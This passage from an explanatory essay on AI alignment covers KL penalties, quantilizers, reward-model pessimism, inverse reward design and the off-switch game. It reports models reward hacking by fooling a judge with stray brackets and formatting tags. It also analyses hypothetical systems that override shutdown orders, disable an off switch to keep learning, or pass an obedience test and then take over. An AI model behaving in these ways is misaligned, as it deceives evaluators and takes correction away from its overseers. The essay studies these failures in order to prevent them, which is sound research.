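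One argument for the KL penalty is that, without it, a model that simply maximizes its score should put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. A model asked for a story would then always tell the same one, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Experiments on translation, summarization and dialogue have found that language models become less fluent and more repetitive when researchers train them only to maximize a reward. On this view, the penalty belongs in the objective from the start because the aim is to update a whole distribution, not to find one best text.

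The Bayesian reading also separates the mistake of aiming at the wrong posterior from the mistake of approximating the right one badly. For example, if developers want a model that never swears, they can give every text with a swear word a weight of 0 and every other text a weight of 1. The posterior is then the old model with those texts removed and all the others in their old proportions. Developers can approximate it by training the model further, or by discarding any answer with a swear word and sampling again.

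*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole course of action, which matters for the problem of many small choices. With beta at 1, an agent would fix the results of 20 coin tosses in advance, incurring a penalty of nearly 14 nats, only if that sequence scored about 14 points above the average one. A penalty on the whole course of action therefore doesn't have the loophole the stock trader exploited, though a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty for any sequence.

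Beta sets how much the reward counts as evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a weak penalty (low beta) as treating the reward as almost certainly true, and a strong one as making a modest update. Reward models usually have a scale with a defined meaning. In the standard statistical model of human choices, a score 10 points higher means that the odds of a person preferring that answer are e¹⁰ to 1. With beta at 1, training multiplies the answer's relative weight by those same odds.

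That would be sensible if the reward model were right. But in two of the studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, people comparing answers agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time, so odds of 22,000 to 1 in favour of one strange answer over all the ordinary ones are suspect. A careful Bayesian would discount such a score, but the formula uses it undiscounted. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that reward models have exploitable flaws and that their account gives little guidance on settings such as beta. The Bayesian reading explains the objective's form well, but it does not ensure that the reward model's scores are good evidence.

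### An average limit against a cap on every option

Suppose developers stop training once the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy reaches 10 nats. A quantilizer with q = e⁻¹⁰, which picks from about the top 1 in 22,000 actions, has the same divergence. If the reference policy causes a disaster once in a million times, the KL limit lets the disaster's probability rise to about 76%, while the quantilizer caps it at about 2.2%.

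KL divergence is a weak constraint here because it averages logarithms. Logarithms grow slowly, so making an event 22,000 times as likely adds 10 nats per unit of probability the policy gives that event, and making it 760,000 times as likely adds only 13.5. Averaging lets a policy use nearly all of its KL limit on one event and behave like the reference policy the rest of the time. The quantilizer's cap on each option prevents this. To keep the probability of the same disaster to 1%, developers would need a KL limit of about 0.08 nats, which allows hardly any training, whereas a quantilizer can diverge by up to 9.2 nats.

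These are worst cases, in which the proxy gives the disaster a very high score. In ordinary cases the cap costs rather little. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, the best policy within 10 nats averages about 4.5 standard deviations above the reference policy's mean, and the quantilizer about 4.1. (Heavy-tailed errors change this picture.)

Penalizing KL divergence differs slightly from limiting it, but the difference may not matter much in practice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites a finding that, at the same divergence, an explicit KL penalty yields a higher proxy score than early stopping but no more true reward.

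### Penalizing the ratio itself

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is "too weak" and add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. Apart from constants, this divergence is the average of the ratio π(x)/π₀(x) under the new policy, whereas the KL divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm.

They choose it because it measures how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the scores on the reference policy's answers, and let C be the average ratio. The new policy's average error is at most ε·√C. Suppose a reward model is exact except that it overrates the one-in-a-million answer by 10 points. Its ε is √(10⁻⁶ × 10²), or 0.01, which would look excellent in any test. A policy with an average ratio of 100 can gain at most 0.1 points from the error, while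 the KL-regularized policy with beta at 0.5 gains almost all 10.

A quantilizer with q = e⁻¹⁰ has a divergence of 10 nats, and its average and largest ratios are both about 22,000. Developers could limit a policy to any one of these three values, and the table gives the highest probability a rare event could have under each limit.

| Probability under the reference policy | KL divergence limited | Average ratio limited | Every ratio capped |
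|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 76% | 15% | 2.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 52% | 0.47% | 0.0022% |
| 1 in a trillion | 39% | 0.015% | 0.0000022% |

The KL limit hardly depends on how rare the event was, which is a serious weakness if the worst outcomes come from things people almost never do.

The contrast is just as sharp when a penalty replaces the limit. If scores span a range R, the KL penalty alone lets an answer become up to about e^(R/β) times as likely as under the reference model. Huang and colleagues prove that the combined penalty holds this to roughly 1 + R/β. With a range of 10 and β at 0.5, the bound is 485 million for the KL penalty alone and 21 for the combined penalty. By their equation, the one-in-a-million answer becomes 18 times as likely, so the model gives it about once in 55,000 times, compared with 99.8% of the time with the KL penalty alone.

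They also construct a case with four possible answers. A safe answer is worth 0.5 and has a reference probability of 1/2. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other 0, have a probability of 1/(2n) each. The last answer is worth 0 and has the remaining probability. If the preference data contain neither rare answer, the reward model may swap their values. In that case, with n = 1,000 and beta = 0.05, the KL-regularized policy gives the worthless rare answer about 96% of the time. Its expected true value is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy. With the combined penalty, the policy gives that answer 0.5% of the time and has an expected true value of 0.50.

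A better beta would largely rescue the KL penalty here, since at 0.15 it earns 0.47. The combined penalty is much more forgiving, though, and still earns 0.48 at a beta of 0.005. (A more elaborate construction in the same paper defeats every choice of beta for the KL-based method.)

Their experiments show the same pattern. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize online posts, using either their chi-squared method or direct preference optimization (DPO), a common KL-based method that needs no separate reward model. GPT-4o judged how often the summaries beat a baseline. At a usual setting, with beta at 0.05 and one pass through the data, the two methods performed about equally, winning 56.5% and 55.8% of comparisons. With beta at 0.005 and four passes, the chi-squared method still won 51.6%, while DPO won 0.5%. The stronger penalty prevented a collapse when the settings were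 bad, but did not make the best model noticeably better. Overtraining still hurt the chi-squared method, whose win rate with beta at 0.05 fell to 48.0% after four passes.

Sriraman and Block argue against using chi-squared to pick among a model's answers. They prove that it can do arbitrarily worse on win rate than their own penalty, which leads to a quantilizer. They add that well-tuned best-of-n mostly beat the chi-squared method in earlier experiments. The cap also does better in the table for rare disasters, but it is harder to build into training than into a choice among finished answers.

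### When the reference policy is weak

Like the quantilizer's cap, the KL penalty limits the probability of good answers as well as bad ones. If the answer that the reference policy gives one time in a million is a correct proof, a beta of 1 still limits its probability to 2%.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that no method of choosing answers can avoid this loss entirely. Suppose a good policy always gives one particular answer, and let C be 1 divided by that answer's probability under the reference policy. For any method that relies on the reference policy and an imperfect reward model, and any C of at least 16, there are cases where the method falls short of the good policy by at least ¼·ε·√C, where ε is the reward model's error. If ε is 0.01 and the reference policy gives the good answer 1% of the time, the loss in those cases is at least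 0.025. If it gives the good answer 0.01% of the time, the loss is at least 0.25, on a scale that may run only from 0 to 1. Developers can reduce the loss with a better reward model or a better reference policy.

A KL penalty can slow learning of the intended task. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports training an image generator to draw the right number of objects, which it initially did 28% of the time. After 2,000 steps, its accuracy was 41% with beta at 0.04, 56% with beta at 0.01 and 77% with no penalty. The training prompts asked for at most nine objects. When asked for ten, the model trained with the strongest penalty succeeded 9% of the time, and the one trained without a penalty 28%.

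Whether the drawback is worth accepting depends on how easily the model can cheat the reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on school arithmetic problems. A fixed rule checked the answers in some runs, and another language model judged them in others.

| Model and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
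|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, fixed rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, fixed rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, model as judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, model as judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When a fixed rule scored the answers, the KL penalty lowered the weaker model's accuracy by eight points and the stronger model's by almost nothing. When a judge scored them, leaving out the penalty ruined the stronger model, because the models learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and invented formatting tags. Some developers now drop the penalty when a rule can check the answers, and the results in the top half of the table suggest why.

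### Loosening the anchor selectively

A penalty on every answer also holds back improvements that the reward model has scored correctly. He et al. therefore apply it only where the score looks doubtful. For each picture, they compute the share of other pictures in the batch that it beats on the proxy score and on two other reward models. The proxy score is doubtful when a picture does far better on it than on the other two, and they penalize only the most doubtful pictures, about 10%.

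They also periodically replace the reference policy with the current model and add a bonus for variety. On the counting task, this combination matched the 77% that training reached without a penalty, and it raised accuracy on ten objects to 38%. In a further test, the proxy was GenEval, which measures whether a picture contains what the prompt describes. As an independent check, they used HPSv3, a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

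| Training | GenEval (the proxy) | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty, beta 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Selective penalty, resets and variety bonus | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The selective method avoided most of the damage and kept the full gain on the proxy. But by the independent measure, its pictures were slightly worse than before training, while training with the ordinary KL penalty improved picture quality. He and colleagues report gains on some other measures, though two of those come from the same reward models the method used to select which pictures to penalize.

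Replacing the reference policy also weakens the guarantee. Ackermann and colleagues show that the optimum after i rounds of training, with a reset between rounds, is the same as the optimum of a single round with beta divided by i. Two rounds with beta at 1 therefore have the same optimum as one round with beta at 0.5, and the probability of the one-in-a-million answer rises from 2% after the first round to 99.8% after the second. In practice, resets raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate on summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, as scored by a stronger reward model that stood in for human judgement. Lowering beta alone did not achieve this, so something besides the weaker KL penalty must have helped.

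Ackermann and colleagues think it was the flatness of the region where training ended up. If true value changes only gradually between similar answers, a proxy score that jumps between them must be wrong somewhere, and a sharp peak in the score is probably an error. Their gradient regularization drops the KL penalty and maximizes

E_π[U] − γ · ‖∇E_π[U]‖²,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is large where a small change to the network would change the score a lot, so the penalty steers training towards flatter regions.

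It did better than the KL penalty in all four arithmetic settings. On general instructions with a three-billion-parameter model, it won 59.2% of comparisons, against 52.8% for the KL penalty and 44.2% for no penalty. The margins for smaller models were under two points. GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so these win rates measure how well the outputs matched one model's preferences, which is quite different from measuring human value.

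The formal argument assumes continuous actions, which language models do not have, and sharp errors. The second assumption fits the thin spikes in the proxies that Cross and colleagues constructed, which Ackermann and colleagues did not consider. It does not fit the restaurant agent, which trades customer satisfaction for meals at the wrong rate. That error is smooth, and a gradient penalty has no particular tendency to remove it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy with a flat but mistaken peak could make their method cause reward hacking, although they have not seen this happen. Gradient regularization also does not limit how far the system can move from the reference policy, so it does not provide even a loose bound on disasters that people almost never cause.

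## Keeping the system uncertain about what is valued

KL regularization limits how far a system can move in pursuit of a score, but the system still treats the score as its goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and several colleagues propose a system whose goal is to give people what they want, and which starts out not knowing what that is. It treats a written reward, an order or an attempt to switch it off as evidence about what people want, so it has a reason to ask questions, accept correction and leave alone things nobody has told it about.

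### What a written reward leaves open

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who is building a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. She doesn't think of lava, and when the robot meets some, its sensors produce a more or less arbitrary reading and it may drive in.

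Inverse reward design means working back from the reward that Alice wrote to the rewards she might have meant. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the settings they have in mind. If V is a candidate for what Alice really wants, the probability that she would write the reward U is

P(U | V) ∝ exp( c · E[V of the robot's behaviour when it optimizes U in those settings] ),

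where c measures how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate.

The settings Alice had in mind included grass, and her reward kept the robot off it, so candidate rewards that rate grass highly become unlikely. Because those settings had no lava, a candidate that gives lava −10 and another that gives it +10 reward the same behaviour there, and their probabilities don't change. The robot correctly ends up fairly sure about grass and unsure about lava.

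### Why an average is not a restraint

Being unsure of the reward for lava does not keep the robot out of it. If the reward is equally likely to be −10 or +10, lava is worth 0 on average, which is better than grass at −0.2. A robot that maximizes expected reward will therefore drive through lava to avoid the grass.

The same thing happens whenever a system cannot learn more about its reward. Its expected reward under many candidate functions is its reward under their average, which is itself one fixed function. Suppose the system at the railway junction gives 95% probability to the flawed ratings, on which a collision is worth 1.0, and 5% to the ratings people really hold, on which it is worth 0. The collision then averages 0.95, more than the 0.9 for sending both trains straight on, so the system crashes the trains every time. It would choose differently only if it gave the ratings people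 really hold a probability above 10%.

Uncertainty about what is valued makes a system cautious only when combined with something else, which could be a chance to learn more, a decision rule based on the worst case, or diminishing returns in the candidate values themselves.

Stuart Armstrong has argued for the importance of diminishing returns. Suppose a system has 100 units of resources to spend, and thinks that A is the right value with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. If each value grows in proportion to what the system spends on it, a unit is worth 0.6 when spent on A and 0.4 when spent on B. Everything goes to A, and if B was right, people get nothing. If each value grows with the square root of the spending instead, the system maximizes

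0.6·√a + 0.4·√(100 − a).

The best split is proportional to the squares of the probabilities, 0.36 to 0.16, which gives about 69 units to A and 31 to B. People then get 83% of what was possible if A is right and 55% if B is. The system is still maximizing expected value, and it hedges because the first units given to either value do the most good.

The amount of protection depends on the shape of the returns curve. With square-root returns, a value with a probability of 1% gets about 0.01 units out of 100 and reaches 1% of its potential. With logarithmic returns, each value's share equals its probability, so the unlikely value gets 1 unit, and leaving it with nothing would be infinitely bad. Some choices, such as whether two trains collide, can't be split at all.

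The candidates also need a common scale. In the linear case, doubling all the numbers used to express B would make a unit spent on B worth 0.8, and the system would give everything to B instead. The probabilities alone don't determine which scale is right. Hedging also doesn't protect a value that is not among the candidates.

### The off-switch game

A chance to learn changes the system's behaviour without any of these assumptions about returns. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a system that tries to get as much value as possible for the person in charge, but doesn't know what an act it is considering is worth to her. It can act at once without consulting her, announce the act and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

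Suppose a system thinks there is a 60% chance that an act is worth +1 to its user and a 40% chance that it is worth −2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. If the system waits and the user knows what the act is worth to her, she will allow it when it is worth +1 and stop it when it is worth −2, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6. The system leaves its off switch alone because it can learn from her decision whether the act is worth doing.

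With a person who never errs, waiting is never the worse choice, whatever the system believes. Its advantage over the better of the other two options is

min( E[max(V, 0)], E[max(−V, 0)] ),

where V is the act's true value to her. In the example, this is the smaller of 0.6 and 0.8. It is positive whenever the system thinks that the act might be good and might be bad.

For waiting to help, her decision has to depend on what the act is worth. If the system regarded her as a random process, like lightning that might strike the switch, waiting would never be better than the best alternative. The next table shows what happens when she makes the wrong decision one time in ten.

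| Chance of +1 and of −2 | Her error rate | Acting at once | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0% | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 60% and 40% | 10% | −0.2 | 0.46 |
| 95% and 5% | 0% | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 95% and 5% | 10% | 0.85 | 0.845 |

In the last row, the system overrides her. With those beliefs, it waits only for someone who errs less than about 9.5% of the time. If its beliefs were split 60% to 40%, it would wait for anyone who errs less than about 43% of the time.

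These figures assume that she errs equally often whatever is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that people make fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher. If she errs 10% of the time when a gain of 1 is at stake, then in their model she errs only 1.2% of the time when a loss of 2 is at stake. Waiting is then worth 0.854, which is just enough to make the system wait after all.

They also derive a general formula. Suppose the system's belief about V follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and let h(v) be the probability that she allows an act of value v. The advantage of waiting is then

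σ² · E[h′(V)] − |μ| · P(she overrules the system's best guess).

The first term is what the system gains from her knowledge. It grows with the system's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the act's value. The second term is what the system would expect to lose if she pressed the switch at random.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a debate about whether it is a feature or a bug that such systems treat a shutdown order only as evidence, which they can override. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible. But if the system in the last row is overconfident and the real odds are 60% to 40%, overriding the person gives her −0.2 on average, while waiting would have given her 0.46.

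A system that knows nothing about what people want can't identify anything useful to propose, so developers can't solve this by making it as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a system produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait and less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance between a system too certain to let people switch it off and one too uncertain to be worth having.

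The off-switch game is a small example of an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines what happens when the game repeats, the person makes mistakes or giving feedback lowers the payoff. Small changes of these kinds can remove a system's corrigibility, meaning its tendency to accept correction. In the third row of the table, for example, the system would lose its corrigibility if interrupting the person lowered the payoff by more than 0.1. The paper also suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, since nearly corrigible behaviour may still prevent the worst outcomes. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the off-switch game to two machines and a person, and works out when the machines will defer in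 one special case.

### When there is nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the system can learn what the act is worth only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources of information, a system might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the second row of the table, waiting is worth 0.46, but the system would get 0.6 if it could disable the switch, study the person until it knew what the act was worth, and go ahead only if the act was good for her.

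Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection, which Yudkowsky has defended. Suppose a system gives equal probability to three utility functions and begins to optimize the first. Its programmers reach for the off switch, which rules out that function. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the system could score 100 on either remaining function by optimizing it, but would then score 0 on the other. Guessing has an expected score of 50, and so does a half-and-half mixture. If the system shuts down, the programmers will pursue the correct function with less skill and score 60, so shutting down is better than guessing.

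But it can also avoid shutdown, learn from people's behaviour which function is correct, and then score 100. If the system can foresee that it will learn this, it has a reason to resist the programmers now.

Making the system believe that it can learn nothing from watching people would probably not keep it willing to shut down. It was willing only because it expected the programmers to pursue the correct function, and if they do, watching them is informative. If people's behaviour instead reveals nothing because it serves both functions reasonably well, a capable system can probably find something that serves both even better. And if the uncertainty has no connection with what people do, the system has no reason to defer to them. It will learn what it can, average over the remaining possibilities and maximize the average.

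The objection matters only if the system ends up with a wrong function, since with the right one people would get 100 instead of 60. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an extreme example in which a system is sure that people want a universe full of paperclips and unsure only about the colour. It will carefully learn their favourite colour and then fill the universe with paperclips of that colour.

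The post also relays Russell's reply to Yudkowsky that a system could become certain of something so bad only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero at the start. In Russell's proposal, the system begins with a weak prior over many utility functions and converges gradually as it asks and observes. He also questioned whether staying on to observe is harmless. The system might use scarce resources or block a railway line while it observes, and if it isn't sure that people would allow that, it has a reason to ask about that too.

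This second reply is somewhat persuasive. Someone who reaches for the off switch is also giving evidence against letting the system keep observing. The system would carry on only if it modelled her behaviour as a mistake, and the outcome would then depend on whether that model was right.

Russell added that if the system's final function differs from the true one by 0.1%, people should still get at least 99.9% of the possible utility, probably far more than they could get on their own. This is roughly true if the function is slightly wrong about every outcome, but it can fail completely if the errors are rare and large, as in the spiked functions of Cross and colleagues. Russell's reply therefore assumes that value is not fragile in the way Yudkowsky fears.

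Yudkowsky replied that a system stops investigating when further evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. It then maximizes the average of the value functions it still considers possible, and he expects that average to be far from human values for any learning rule that people now know how to write down. He agreed that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, and that a perfect rule would produce an AI nobody needed to switch off. But if someone left out a line of the rule, the system would not let them add it later.

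The post concludes that the main disagreement is over whether a system could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. That seems to me an accurate description of the exchange, but the two positions are closer than they look, because both imply that uncertainty makes a system defer to people while it has much to learn from them, and that what happens afterwards depends on its prior.

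### When the starting beliefs are wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a small mistake can remove the deference. A system can choose a safe act worth 1 or a risky act worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky act is worth either +2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, and the system calculates the risky act's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

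Adding an off switch doesn't help. An order to shut down only gives the system information about θ, and its faulty formula assigns the risky act a higher value than shutting down for both values of θ. In the 5% of cases where the formula is wrong and θ is 1, the system takes the risky act despite the order and loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6.

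Carey then tries several repairs. If the developers hard-code the system to obey shutdown orders, the person can achieve an average of 0.9. But a system that can avoid the states in which the switch works will avoid them, and the losses return. If the developers offer a large reward for shutting down, the system shuts itself down even when nothing is wrong. If they instead offer exactly what the system would have earned by carrying on, even a trivial gain from avoiding the switch will lead the system to avoid it.

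Carey points out that a wrong prior causes the same trouble, so the problem isn't limited to sign errors, which may sound contrived. Checking the model against people's behaviour doesn't always reveal the fault. Under one proposal, the system obeys for a fixed number of steps and takes over only if its model has predicted the orders accurately. Carey describes a system that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and gives both the same name. It predicts every order perfectly, passes the test and then always takes the bad action.

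The theorems about deference assume that the system's beliefs are sound, but people want an off switch for when those beliefs are unsound. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the prior or the reward function is wrong. The difficult part is ensuring that the system has no incentive to remove the module.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also places safety outside the main reward. It covers environments with an off switch, a catastrophic action and a way for the system to permanently replace its rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any reward it could otherwise earn. Across such environments, no single reward function that a system maximizes can satisfy all five of the standard conditions for corrigibility. The paper instead proposes a ranked set of separate rewards, in which the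 system considers its task only after satisfying the safety rewards above it.

### Planning for the worst case

A system that can't ask anyone what is valued can still plan for the worst case. The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* samples candidate reward functions and takes the route with the highest worst-case reward across them. If lava might be worth −10 or +10, the robot counts it as −10 and goes round it.

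Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used simulated maps to test a robot that was uncertain about its true reward. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. It still entered lava much less often than a robot that took its reward literally. The task became considerably harder for both robots when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into a known type of terrain, because the classifier could label lava as the target. The experiment measured only whether the robot touched lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly.

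A robot that plans for the worst case across candidate rewards needs a zero point for each reward, and its choice can depend on that zero point even when the evidence is the same. A robot that maximizes the average reward doesn't need one. Suppose option A is better than option B by 5 under one candidate reward and worse by 1 under another. If B counts as zero under both, the worst case for A is −1, and the robot picks B. If A counts as zero under both, the worst case for B is −5, and the robot picks A.

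Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several zero points. When the zero is the robot's starting position, the robot tends to stay there if it is very uncertain. Setting the zero at the robot's typical behaviour in training worked best. An uncertain robot then falls back on that behaviour, so the best method was partly a form of anchoring. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension, also lists comparison with a baseline as one way to make the robot cautious.

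A drawback is that the robot also avoids good surprises. It would go round a pot of gold for the same reason it goes round lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer will solve this problem. They also say the method can't work well unless the candidate rewards include something close to the true reward.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply worst-case planning to dangers that the designers cannot describe. Their idealized agent has beliefs about a large set of world-models, each of which predicts both what the agent will observe and what reward it will get. It takes the most probable models until together they cover some chosen share of its belief, such as 95%, and follows the policy with the best worst case among them. (Gillen's method for choosing q uses a similar worst case, over value functions.)

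The agent's decisions depend heavily on the share of its belief it covers. In the earlier example, an act has a 95% chance of being worth +1 and a 5% chance of being worth −2. An agent that covers 99% of its belief considers the bad case and declines, while one that covers 90% ignores it and acts. A low share can make this rule more reckless than plain averaging. If the chances are 60% and 40%, an agent that covers only 50% considers only the favourable model and acts, even though the act's expected value is −0.2.

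Because a pessimistic agent avoids anything new, Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent lets the mentor decide when the mentor seems likely to beat the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin. They prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks the mentor falls towards zero.

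Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. With suitable settings, the agent will never cause such an event unless the mentor has already caused it, with a probability as close to 1 as the designers like. The designers don't need to know how to define the event, as long as it belongs to a broad class they chose in advance.

To see roughly why, suppose the true world-model has a double that makes the same predictions until the event occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. Say the agent initially thinks the double is 1% as likely as the true model. Since their predictions match until the event, nothing the agent observes before then can change that ratio. Even after it has learned everything else, the double still has about 1% of its belief, so if it considers enough models to cover 99.5% of its belief, it must include the double.

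This deals directly with outcomes that people almost never cause, where the KL penalty is weakest. But curing a disease for the first time is also an event that has never happened, so the agent would leave that to the mentor as well. The proof requires the true world to be among the models, and Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the calculation is intractable in general. They also cite experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. (Researchers have applied pessimism to the imitation of people too, without a reward.)

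### Pessimism in trained reward models

Yudkowsky's other complaint about assistance games is that nobody knows how to build this kind of uncertainty into a neural network. Russell answered that this is true only of deep learning systems. But most current systems use deep learning, and their developers use rougher substitutes for this uncertainty.

The older method is an ensemble, in which developers train several reward models on the same human judgements and use the lowest of their scores, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

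An ensemble can only detect errors that its members don't share, and models that learn from the same data may well share their mistakes. In the earlier example, the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million answer by 10 points. If four out of five reward models score that answer correctly, using the lowest score removes the problem. But suppose all five overrate it by 10 points, give or take a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and agree about ordinary answers. The lowest score is then still about 8.8 points too high. With a KL penalty and beta at 0.5, the trained model would give the bad answer about 98% of the time, compared with 99.8% for a single reward model.

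*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) lowers the reward for an action when an ensemble's value estimates for it differ, and adds a second signal by also lowering the reward when the people who rated the action disagree. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking than with standard methods. That figure comes from small grid worlds, though Singha also tested the method on simulated walking and hopping robots. Three simulated annotators stood in for the human raters.

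The method assumes that the reward can be badly wrong only where disagreement is high. This assumption fails if every rater makes the same mistake and every network learns it, and the system would then optimize for the mistake at full strength. People may also disagree because they want different things, not because any of them is wrong, and a system that discounts whatever they disagree about will favour options that nobody objects to.

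In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) use a single reward model and train it to be pessimistic. They start with an ordinary reward model and adjust it to minimize

(its score for the best-of-n answers it selects) − (its score for the reference policy's answers) + λ · (its error in predicting human preferences).

If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, best-of-n will find answers of that kind, and the first term will be large. Training then lowers those answers' scores unless the human comparisons support them. The last term keeps the model from giving low scores to everything.

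Researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model, with and without a KL penalty, to summarize online posts, and had a larger language model compare its summaries with ones written by people.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
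| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse, but the pessimistic one did not. This is good evidence that a model can diverge far from the reference policy without being ruined. The pessimistic method's 40.8% was a negligible improvement on the 40.2% from standard practice, although it also won 57.2% of direct comparisons between the two. Combining pessimism with a KL penalty gave a worse result than using either alone.

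A second test used a known true reward, the probability a language model assigned to a film review being positive. The pessimistic method scored 98.3%, DPO 95.0% and the standard method 91.8%.

If developers drop the KL penalty, all the protection must come from the reward model. A policy that diverges from the reference policy by 114 nats could always give an answer that the reference policy would give once in 10⁴⁹ attempts. Xu and colleagues prove that their method performs nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the preference data cover, if the true reward is among the functions their network can represent. Russell's reply to Yudkowsky depends on a very similar assumption about the system's prior, and a network trained on comparisons of summaries gives little reason to think that assumption holds for human values as a whole.

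## Two views that reject restraint as the answer

Some researchers reject mild optimization, KL regularization and reward uncertainty because they expect a restrained system to be too weak for the work that matters most. Others think a system with well-learned values would not exploit the flaws in its objective, so it would not need restraint.

### Tasks that may need strong optimization

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, have long argued that one developer building a safe system is not enough, because another will eventually build a dangerous one. To make the world safe, a system would have to prevent this, and they doubt that a system weak enough to be safe could.

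In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) explain what makes projects on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project hard. Such a project takes a great many actions, and only a tiny share of the possible sequences succeed. Nobody can write out the steps beforehand, so the developers have to specify the result instead. The obstacles are also new and call for many different skills. A system that can overcome obstacles nobody foresaw must keep finding new routes to the same result, so Barnett and Gillen conclude that it will behave much like an agent pursuing a goal.

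They then argue that training a system on its behaviour specifies its goal very imprecisely, since many different goals fit the same behaviour. The system may pursue something its developers never intended while doing the equivalent of years of human work, with many opportunities to do something irreversible. The same imprecision would presumably affect a restraint, so developers who can't reliably train a system to have a particular goal may not be able to reliably train it to stop at the top 1% of human plans either.

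Barnett and Gillen argue that current methods are unlikely to produce a safe and powerful system, not that such a system is impossible. They think AI can do easier work, such as writing fairly simple code, both usefully and safely. Only a year before making this argument with Barnett, Gillen had proposed the method for setting q from knowledge of value, intending it for a mildly optimizing assistant that would help with alignment research. By 2024, he and Barnett counted alignment research among the hard tasks.

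A cap on whole plans does make such tasks very difficult. Suppose a project has 50 obstacles, and the people in the reference distribution get past each obstacle half the time. About one plan in 10¹⁵ gets past all of them. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 can raise that to at most one in 10¹².

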